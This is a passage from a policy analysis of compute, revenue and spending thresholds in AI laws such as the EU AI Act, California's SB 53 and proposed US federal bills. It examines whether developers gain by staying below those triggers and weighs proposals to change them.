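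Events in 2025 seem to have followed the forecast fairly well. Epoch's count rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 around the middle of 2025. At that pace it would have reached about 42 by December, close to the forecast of 45. If all 22 of Epoch's uncertain models were above the line, the mid-year count would have been 55, still within the forecast range. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins mentioned a "few" models above 10^26, which fits the lower part of the forecast range for that threshold better than the middle. Epoch's list ends too early to test the forecasts of 77 and 24 for the end of 2026.

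A second forecast gives similar numbers for 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run, chip prices and training time, instead of the world's total compute. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 it projects 235, with a range of 61 to 528 across the same scenarios. The agreement with Kumar and Manning's 24 is encouraging, but both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, so they could share its errors.

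Both are also poor guides to how many models will trigger legal duties. The database includes only notable models that developers have announced, so it leaves out secret in-house ones, but it includes models sold only in China or only in the United States. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions once, although some of those versions could trigger duties of their own.

### Why compute growth narrows the room and efficiency widens it

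Kumar and Manning report that the training compute of frontier models has grown about four to five times a year. A developer keeping pace with this trend takes 17 to 20 months to go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Fast-growing developers therefore pass through the range in which only the EU imposes compute-based duties, even if the law doesn't change.

The forecast shows the same thing for the whole industry. Subtracting its middle figures gives a rough estimate that about 38 of the 45 models above the EU's line at the end of 2025 would be below the American one. By the end of 2028, 84 of 165 would be, or about half. The number of new models between the two lines stays at around 15 a year, while the number above 10^26 grows from 7 to 34 a year. The band between the lines therefore shrinks as a share of the industry, but it doesn't empty, because new developers keep entering it from below.

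More efficient training has the opposite effect. The thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, so developers who get more from each operation can build a better model without crossing one. *Kimi K3* claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, which Moonshot released a year earlier. If that means the same performance for 40% of the compute, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP by K3's methods would match one trained with 2.25 × 10^25 by K2's. At the same rate of progress, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in about two and a half years. That rate is only an illustration, because it comes from one company's comparison of two of its own models.

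Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. A shortage of chips can thus keep a developer under a compute threshold while its models keep improving, even if it never considers the law.

Cheaper use adds to the effect. Fortune gives the price of a million output tokens as $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Claude Fable. For the price of one answer from Fable, a customer could buy more than fifty of the same length from V4 and keep the best. V4 Flash, trained with a quarter of the computation set by the EU's threshold, shows how a model can improve by using more computation to answer. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash at its highest effort setting roughly matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning, although it knows less than V4 Pro and does worse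 on the hardest agent tasks.

A developer can also use what it saves to build a larger model, as Moonshot did when it increased active parameters from 32 billion to 104 billion. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot argues for more of this in its technical report. It says open developers had improved their post-training while most of their base models stayed near a trillion total parameters, and it predicts that they would fall further behind the best closed models if this continued. If other Chinese developers agree and can get the chips, more of them will cross 10^25, and those that offer their models in Europe will have systemic-risk duties.

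The prediction is plausible because the leading companies benefit from better methods too. Suppose everyone's efficiency improves 2.5 times a year, but only the leaders also use four to five times as much compute each year. A developer that stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has a much better model each year but falls further behind the frontier, except where distillation or longer reasoning closes some of the gap.

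In discussing thresholds, Kumar and Manning ask whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. Whether that developer's room becomes more dangerous depends on the answer. If defenders have stronger models than attackers, they can use them to find and fix weaknesses first, so a model may become less dangerous as it falls behind. But a model that can explain how to make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a newer model can explain it better.

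## Whether developers gain by staying below a trigger

A developer that holds its models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the EU's systemic-risk duties but gives up the capability that further training would have added. It gains only if compliance and the risk of fines would have cost more than the profit it loses by having a weaker model. The laws state their maximum penalties, but estimates of compliance costs are few and rough.

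### Penalties

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (amended), large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, plus unpaid fees |
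| China's Interim Measures, where no other law sets a penalty | Warning, public criticism, an order to correct, or suspension of the service |

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports the 3% ceiling on fines under the Act's transparency rules, and Article 101 sets the same ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

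For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $60 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The company could owe California several million dollars if the attorney general treated a missing framework and each missing report as separate violations. In China, the cost of a suspension depends on how much the service earns. A chatbot that earns $200 million a year would lose about $550,000 for each day offline.

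A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP avoids the risk of a fine for breaking the EU's systemic-risk duties, but it still faces the same maximum fine under Article 101, even if its only breach is neglecting its copyright policy. Avoiding the systemic-risk fine is worth little to a developer that intends to comply. If the $2 billion company faced a 2% chance each year of a fine at the full ceiling, its expected cost would be $1.2 million a year.

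*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) argues that high compliance costs push firms to get around the AI Act while heavy fines discourage them from breaking it openly, which makes lawful avoidance attractive. The paper cites a ceiling of €35 million or 7% of global revenue, which applies to banned uses of AI, but the argument also works with a ceiling of 3%. The argument is weaker in California. If complying there cost a company $3 million a year and it expected a single $1 million fine, ignoring the law might look cheaper than redesigning a model to fall outside it.

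### Estimates of compliance costs

The closest official estimate of the work of complying is for a federal rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or that owned very large computing clusters. The companies would also have had to answer questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of adversarial tests. BIS expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*.

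That comes to 333 hours per company. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, the cost would be about $33,500, or 0.03% of a $100 million training run.

Three business groups told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also reports an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company from Peko Wan, who runs the cryptocurrency payments firm Pundi X. Her figures equal 5,000 hours at $114 and $163.10 an hour, so she may have applied the industry-wide total to a single company. Rinehart calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and cites a federal review that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

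The BIS rule would also have been cheaper to follow than the EU's systemic-risk duties, because companies would only have had to report the tests they had run, not carry out new ones or reduce the risks they found. For the AI Act in general, Yew and colleagues cite estimated compliance costs of up to €400,000, or up to 17% of development costs. These figures cannot both describe a frontier model, since 17% of a $100 million training run would be $17 million, roughly forty times €400,000.

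A company that already evaluates its models for the EU can reuse much of that work in the safety framework California requires, so it would save less by staying below the state's threshold than a company starting from nothing.

### A worked example

Consider again the developer with a model of 50 billion active parameters. Training on 34 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and stopping at 30 trillion would take 9 × 10^24. Assume that:

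- the model would bring in $300 million a year
- the developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales
- the systemic-risk duties would cost $3 million a year, enough for ten specialists at $200,000 each and $1 million of outside testing

The developer would lose $3 million in profit if its sales fell by $15 million. It therefore gains by stopping early if the weaker model reduces the developer's sales by less than 5%.

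The scaling formula that Pistillo and Villalobos use puts the weaker model's loss (its error in predicting text) only about 1.9% higher, just under the 2% they consider reliably detectable. No formula converts loss into sales, but customers might well not notice a difference this small, and the developer could make up for some of it by letting the model reason longer. Under these assumptions, staying below the trigger would probably be profitable.

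The result depends heavily on the cost of the duties, which is the least certain assumption:

| Yearly cost of the duties | Sales the developer could afford to lose | Share of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2.5 million | 0.8% |
| $3 million | $15 million | 5% |
| $20 million | $100 million | 33% |

A developer that had planned to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would gain much less by staying below the trigger. At about $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, its planned model would cost $41 million more to train than one using 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer must have expected the larger model to earn that back. Duties costing $3 million would add about 7% to that extra expense, which would change the developer's decision only if the larger model was barely worth training.

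Developers also give up more the longer they stay below the threshold. Frontier developers have increased training compute at least fourfold each year, and by the same formula a fourfold increase lowers loss by about 19%. A developer that stayed at 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a second year would miss that improvement unless it found better methods.

Withdrawing from Europe would usually cost more than complying. If a quarter of the $300 million came from European customers, the developer would lose $15 million in profit to save $3 million in compliance costs. Some customers elsewhere may also want the compliance documents. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* suggests that start-ups may adopt risk assessments and transparency reports voluntarily as buyers and investors come to expect them.

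### Wachter's objection and the voluntary commitments

In *Loopholes in EU AI Regulation*, Wachter objects that the 10^25 threshold rewards providers for designing models to fit under it, whether or not those models become less dangerous. She calls compute an unworkable proxy for danger, because smaller models also produce misinformation and biased output. Her examples include a model from the German company Aleph Alpha that produced racist and sexist text despite being below the threshold. She also expected much smaller models to rival GPT-4.

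The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) makes the related criticism that a compute threshold is not technologically neutral. The law treats two equally capable models differently if one developer relied on a long training run and the other on distillation or longer reasoning, so it favours the latter methods.

Wachter's article appeared in 2024, before the duties for general-purpose models applied, so her point about incentives was a prediction. The worked example supports that prediction for a developer close to the threshold. She also asked whether a small model distilled from a large one would count as a systemic-risk model. The Commission later decided not to count the large model's training, which makes distillation more attractive to a developer that wants to stay below 10^25 FLOP.

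The usual reply is that leading developers would avoid little by staying below a trigger. Brookings points out that much of SB 53 writes into law what major companies already say they do, and that Anthropic endorsed the act partly for that reason. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares frontier AI laws with the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit and finds that both include transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation. If a company would test its models and publish a safety policy anyway, staying below a threshold spares it only the extra filings and the risk of fines.

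This reply is convincing for companies such as Anthropic, whose largest models used far more than 10^25 FLOP in training. It hardly applies to a smaller developer that has made no such commitments and could train its next model with compute on either side of the threshold. Wachter's objection mainly concerns such developers. Even a company that has made voluntary commitments may value the freedom to change them, which it loses once the law applies.

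### What would count as evidence of arbitrage

There seems to be no documented case yet of a developer keeping a frontier model below a compute threshold, or its own revenue below $500 million, because of these laws. Brookings mentions observers who worry that companies might do so, but names no company that has. Yew and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that there was little documentation of firms avoiding the AI Act in practice, and drew many of their examples from other fields. For instance, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified.

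The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no developer is deliberately staying below a trigger, because the duties are recent and a developer has no reason to announce such a decision.

A cluster of declared compute figures just below a threshold would be one sign that developers are deliberately staying under it, especially if few models appeared just above. Nobody currently has the data to check for this properly. The Commission could see a shortage of models at 1.1 × 10^25 from the notices it receives, but not a surplus at 9 × 10^24. Developers don't have to give training compute in their state transparency reports.

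Evidence that a company deliberately stayed below the revenue trigger would be in its contracts and accounts. An investigator might find that a company with $490 million in sales had moved a December project to January, or had taken shares instead of a licence fee from a cloud provider. Either choice could have an ordinary explanation, such as a delayed delivery or a customer short of cash. The evidence would be stronger if the company did the same thing every year its sales came close to $500 million and never in other years.

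An internal document that gives the law as the reason for staying below a trigger would be the most direct evidence. It might come from a whistleblower, a lawsuit or a formal request by the AI Office. A memo recommending that training stop at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the systemic-risk duties would establish the motive. An investigator would also have to show that the risk stayed much the same, for example because the team planned to recover the lost performance through distillation.

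### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law gives a well-measured example of companies staying below a threshold. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report its labour contracts every month, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies the effect using tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

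The number of firms normally falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The researchers looked for breaks in that line. Among manufacturing firms in 2000, they found more firms than expected with 46 to 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer than expected up to about 59. Beyond that, the line continued at a lower level. From its shape, they calculated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, or about €13,900 a year for a firm with 59 workers after an adjustment for fixed costs.

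Firms also tended to stop growing at 49 employees. Of the firms that size, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below 50 were unusually productive, which suggests that some would otherwise have grown. Their employees worked about 3.6% more hours a year than expected. A developer that lets a model reason longer instead of training it further is doing something similar to a firm that extends hours instead of hiring.

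Splitting companies into subsidiaries does not explain the whole effect, because Garicano and colleagues found the same break among independent firms.

The French result shows that modest costs can change how companies behave, but there are several reasons to doubt that AI developers would respond the same way. Garicano and colleagues studied about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53, and a few dozen models are too few to reveal a small cluster just below a trigger.

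Measurement is a second difficulty. Firms know how many people they employ, and the tax records were accurate enough to show the drop at 50. When Garicano and colleagues modelled larger errors, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale instead of 0.15, the bulge became almost impossible to see. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates of training compute are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about 0.8 on the same scale. Even if every developer near the 10^25 FLOP threshold were avoiding it, these estimates would probably not show a cluster.

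Frontier developers also grow much faster than French manufacturers. A manufacturer can stay at 49 employees for years and keep its customers, but a developer that kept its compute fixed would soon be competing with much stronger models. In one respect, though, a developer can stay below a trigger more easily, because it can plan a training run to finish just under 10^25 FLOP. A French firm that needs a 50th worker must turn down business or ask its staff to work longer.

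Studies of size thresholds in Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India found little clustering of firms just below the thresholds, but those firms grew more slowly. Growth may therefore also be a better test than clustering of whether AI developers are avoiding a threshold. If the training compute of a developer's models rose from 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year and then stayed there while the developer bought more chips, that would be more suspicious than a single model just under the threshold.

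### Chip shortages, efficiency and business strategy

A developer may also stay below a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. Limited compute, such as Moonshot AI's president described, can keep a developer under 10^25 FLOP but gives it no reason to stop at 9.5 × 10^24. If chips were the only constraint, models would be spread fairly smoothly across the threshold, and a developer that obtained more chips would soon cross it.

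Developers may also stay below a compute trigger because their training has become more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* reports that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. These gains make one of the French tests harder to apply to AI. Unusual productivity in firms just below 50 employees suggested that they were holding back, but an unusually good model just below 10^25 FLOP may only show that its developer has better methods.

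Business strategy is a third explanation. A smaller model costs less to run for each customer, and one that fits on cheaper hardware can reach more buyers. A company with these motives would have chosen the number of parameters first, and its total compute would follow from that number and the amount of good training text. An investigator could check whether the company cut the planned number of tokens as its compute estimate approached 10^25 FLOP, and whether it gave a technical reason for the cut.

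The main training run of DeepSeek's V4 Pro comes to about 3% less compute than the EU's threshold, but this may be for reasons unrelated to the law. DeepSeek may have lacked chips, wanted a model that was cheap to run, or used all the text it considered good enough.

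## Proposals to move or replace the triggers

Any change to the triggers brings some developers under the law and releases others. Most changes also give developers a new way to avoid coverage, either by staying below a threshold or by changing the circumstances that the trigger depends on. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from adjusting the compute threshold to replacing it with research spending or tests of what a model can do.

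### Changing the compute figure

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold itself, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and public bodies.

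The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an obvious comparison, so the review could lead to a proposal for the same figure. That would bring in the rich company from the earlier examples whose model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nearly all of the 25 large models for which Epoch AI had an estimate in mid-2025 would count as frontier models, up from two. Developers already covered would stay covered. Those that sell in Europe already have a reason to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the change would mostly affect developers that don't sell there.

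Raising the threshold to 10^27 would release Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, if Epoch's estimates are right.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. That purpose favours wide coverage for light duties. A small laboratory can file an incident report with little effort, and the report gives the state evidence that a developer outside the law need not provide.

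*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that no fixed figure will work for long. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations when no model on the market had reached it, and Epoch projects that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. The article warns that a rule meant for a handful of systems would then impose audits and reports on many developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

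The same article notes that more efficient training has the opposite effect, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. A legislature that wants to cover only the leading models should therefore raise the threshold as compute grows, while one that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it as training becomes more efficient.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to test every model above 10^26 operations before release. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but updates could be slow because Congress would have to approve each one by joint resolution.

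### Research spending as a trigger

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (July 2025) argues that the characteristics of the company, not of its models, should trigger most frontier regulation. It gives the example of a threshold for annual spending on AI research and development or on compute.

A spending threshold in the hundreds of millions of dollars would cover a large company's models even if they were just under a compute threshold, distilled from a bigger model, or never released. It would also cover a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and almost no sales. But it would exempt small developers with very capable models, such as a firm that distils someone else's model for $8 million.

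Whether a company meets a spending trigger can depend on how the law counts spending. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball counts expenditure that US accounting rules recognise and that goes mainly to frontier AI research, including spending on data and staff. Under this definition, a company that bought $1 billion of chips and wrote them off over five years could argue that only $200 million counted in the first year.

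Ball's draft is stricter about affiliates, because it defines control to include holding at least 25% of a company's votes. A cloud company with a quarter of a laboratory's voting shares would be an affiliate under the draft, but probably not under California's law unless it had some other means of control.

Any spending test also has to separate the cost of developing models from the cost of running them for customers. The same chips may be used for training one week and for serving customers the next. A company near the threshold could attribute more of the chips' cost to serving customers, and an outsider would need the company's internal records to challenge that allocation.

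### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed scope of the House bills and combines compute, revenue and spending. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It has three tiers, and each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
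| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release, including risk assessments; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | The same, plus more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | The same, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

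The bill prints the compute figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors mean 10^26.

An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, had a revenue threshold even for the basic duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded laboratory without revenue would have had no duties under that draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary. The FRONTIER Act applies the basic duties to such a laboratory as soon as it starts training a frontier model.

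The higher tiers still require revenue, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold nothing could remain in the basic tier. Even small sales would eventually move it out of that tier. If the laboratory from the earlier example spent $500 million and sold $20 million worth of services each year, it would reach $1 billion in spending after two years and pass $50 million in revenue halfway through the third. Interest on unspent money might count as revenue too, and at 4% an average balance of about $420 million would earn $50 million over 36 months.

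The bill makes postponing income less useful. It recalculates both totals on the first day of each month, so moving a project from December to January delays a company's change in status by about a month, whereas in California the same move could delay it by a year. Suppose a developer had already spent $1 billion, released its first frontier model on 2 January and earned $250 million that month. It would become a large frontier developer on 1 February. If the bill had been law for more than nine months, the developer would then have 90 days to publish its framework. Under California's law, it would stay in the lower tier until the next January.

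Spending counts under the bill whether a company expenses, capitalises or amortises it, which avoids the difficulty with chips in Ball's draft. But the bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a parent that owns a laboratory directly could argue that its own revenue and spending do not count. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and a few words could correct it.

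The bill would leave two of the state laws' difficulties in place. It describes a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, so two unconnected companies that trained a model one after the other could still each claim to have used less than that amount. A distilled model would still fall outside the ordinary duties if its own training took less than 10^26 operations.

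Distillation matters only for emergency orders. The commerce secretary could order the suspension of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer used it only internally. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs or weights. This rule would not cover a distilled model that already existed when the developer received the order.

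The bill lets a new Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually justify a lower compute threshold. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* proposes letting the official lower that threshold. Under the present text, a developer that matched today's frontier models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have no federal duties until Congress changed the law.

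### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic published an Advanced AI Framework in June 2026 and later turned its ideas into a draft federal bill, AEGIS. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

The spending test would cover a laboratory without sales if it spent enough. The revenue test is narrower than California's because it counts only income from AI. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that trained one frontier model for its own shops would probably not meet it. A company that adds an AI assistant to its office software would have to decide how much of each subscription is income from AI, and could keep the figure low by charging nothing extra for the assistant.

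It is less certain how the draft bill combines these tests. Baker Botts attributes the company tests to the framework and does not quote the bill's definition. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill most likely keeps the framework's structure and adds a compute figure, reportedly 10^25 FLOP.

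The table below compares California's current law with both federal proposals. It assumes that each developer's figures have been the same for three years, that AEGIS uses 10^25 with the framework's company tests, and that all the spending counts under both proposals.

| Developer | California | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS, on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion a year from AI, $5 billion in AI spending, largest model 2 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | Covered |
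| $300 million from AI, $400 million in AI spending, 2 × 10^26 | Light duties | Large tier | Not covered |
| No revenue, $1.2 billion in AI spending, 5 × 10^26 | Light duties | Basic tier | Covered |
| Retailer with $50 billion in sales, none from AI, $200 million in AI spending, 1.2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Basic tier | Not covered |
| Start-up with $50 million from AI, $100 million in AI spending, 3 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | Not covered |
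| Developer with $600 million from AI, $300 million in AI spending, 9.5 × 10^24 | No duties | No duties | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act would require the second developer, the San Francisco company, to have a safety framework and annual audits, while AEGIS would not cover it. The last developer would have no duties under any of the three, because each applies only to developers that meet a compute condition.

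### Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that it would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer companies could absorb the same costs more easily. The article does not name the bill or mention a company test, but Sacks spoke after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation.

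The objection would be strong against a threshold based on compute alone. If 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, then 10^25 cost around $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. But under the framework's company tests, a start-up that trained such a model would have no duties until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research, and a company with that research budget can afford to test its models.

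Sacks's comparison also overstates how far behind a smaller model must be. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 Pro, whose main training run used just under 10^25 FLOP, was only months behind the best models in reasoning. A model trained with a hundredth of the leaders' compute may therefore still be dangerous.

If the bill has dropped the company tests, his objection still applies. Large developers would gain an advantage over small ones because both would need much the same documents and tests.

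### What overriding state law would do

Both bills would stop states from applying some of their own rules. Supporters want one set of duties for the whole country. Co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasts the FRONTIER Act with "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" could be read to protect existing laws.

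The federal act would close some gaps in state law. Its basic transparency report would have to cover risk assessments, so a small frontier developer could no longer meet its duty with product information alone. The act would also cover models used anywhere in interstate commerce, so a company could not avoid it by keeping its model out of New York.

The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder to regulate models below its compute threshold. Its federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but its override of state law protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. California could require risk reports for models above 10^25 operations today, but not if the Act passed. The federal official could only raise the threshold, so only Congress could extend the duties to a developer with a model at 2 × 10^25.

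*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* identifies two other weaknesses in the bill. It has no whistleblower protections, although California's may survive the override because they concern employees rather than a developer's own disclosures. It also has no clause linking the override to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override could remain and leave developers with neither set of rules.

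AEGIS could free developers from duties they now have under state law. Baker Botts reports that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the override covers developers below the bill's company tests, the San Francisco company would lose its basic state duties without gaining any federal ones. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep "full authority to legislate" if there is no strong federal law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

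Several critics quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* think the trade is bad. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues that the draft is weaker than Anthropic's framework, and weaker than some state laws on internal use and reporting deadlines. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the draft gives the government almost no power to make rules, which could also make its thresholds hard to update. Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the override to preserve a larger role for states, including over standards for independent evaluators.

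OpenAI's federal blueprint, published on 2 June, proposes turning recent state laws into a federal framework. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds it far more specific about overriding state laws than about the thresholds. Without the thresholds, nobody can tell which developers would lose their state duties and gain no federal ones.

### Where the federal texts stand

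None of these texts appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Baker Botts still described AEGIS as an early, private draft on 5 November. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another Senate draft, by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, but not its scope.

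The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, and its sponsors moved its core into the FRONTIER Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its three-year override of state laws. Some Republicans also objected to the override, which Representative Chip Roy called a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

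### Tests of what a model can do

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The federal center would consult companies and update the definition regularly.

A good test of this kind would cover a distilled model that could help someone make a pathogen, even if its training took only 10^24 FLOP, and exempt a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP but performed poorly. Developers would also find it harder to use longer reasoning to get around the law, provided that evaluators gave the model as much reasoning time as a determined user could pay for.

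The proposal does not reconcile a definition based on danger with the Center's wish to keep the category relatively small. If fifty models can help make a pathogen, such a definition must include all fifty. Limiting the category to the five leading models would exempt the other forty-five, even though they would be no safer than before.

Capability tests would also give developers new ways to avoid the trigger. A developer could test a model before giving it the tools that make it dangerous, or train it to do badly on the expected questions. Independent evaluators with unpublished tests would make this harder. The tests might also come too late, because they give reliable results only after much of the training, when the developer may already have been using the model internally.

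The law would also need some way to decide which models to test. In its comments on California's draft policy report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends compute as a first filter and capability evaluations as a complement. It judges definitions partly by how well they track risk, resist circumvention, stay clear and adapt. Using both measures makes sense because compute is clearer, while capability tests track risk better.

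### Counting computation at the time of use

The Center for Data Innovation also points out that reasoning models do much of their computation when they answer a question, so two equally capable models can face different rules. None of the federal bills counts this computation. A law could include it by converting extra computation per request into an equivalent amount of training:

E = C × m^0.7

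Here E is the adjusted compute, C is the training compute, and m is the computation the model uses per request, as a multiple of the normal amount. The exponent comes from the mathematics benchmark in Pistillo and Villalobos's review, where ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would reach an adjusted compute of 10^26 FLOP if it used about 32 times the normal computation per request.

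This would cover developers that stop training early and sell longer reasoning instead. But the exponent differs between tasks, and a developer could limit its product to 30 times the normal amount of computation per request while customers ran several requests and kept the best answer. If the developer had published the weights, it could not know how much computation others used.

Counting all the computation used to serve customers would be a poor alternative. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so at a trillion tokens a day it would use 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A weak chatbot would soon pass the threshold if it were popular, while a powerful model that answered only a few difficult questions would not. The total would be more useful for measuring how many people a failure could affect.

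### Combining the tests

Whether a law applies when a developer meets any one of its tests or only when it meets all of them matters as much as the tests themselves. A developer can avoid California's full duties by staying below either the compute or the revenue threshold, but in the EU it has to avoid both the 10^25 presumption and designation.

An American law could follow the EU's approach with a low compute filter and two separate routes to heavier duties. Every general-purpose model above 10^24 FLOP would undergo a short, independent test for dangerous capabilities, and a developer of any size would have full safety duties for a model that failed. A company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI development would need a safety framework for all its models, including distilled and internal ones.

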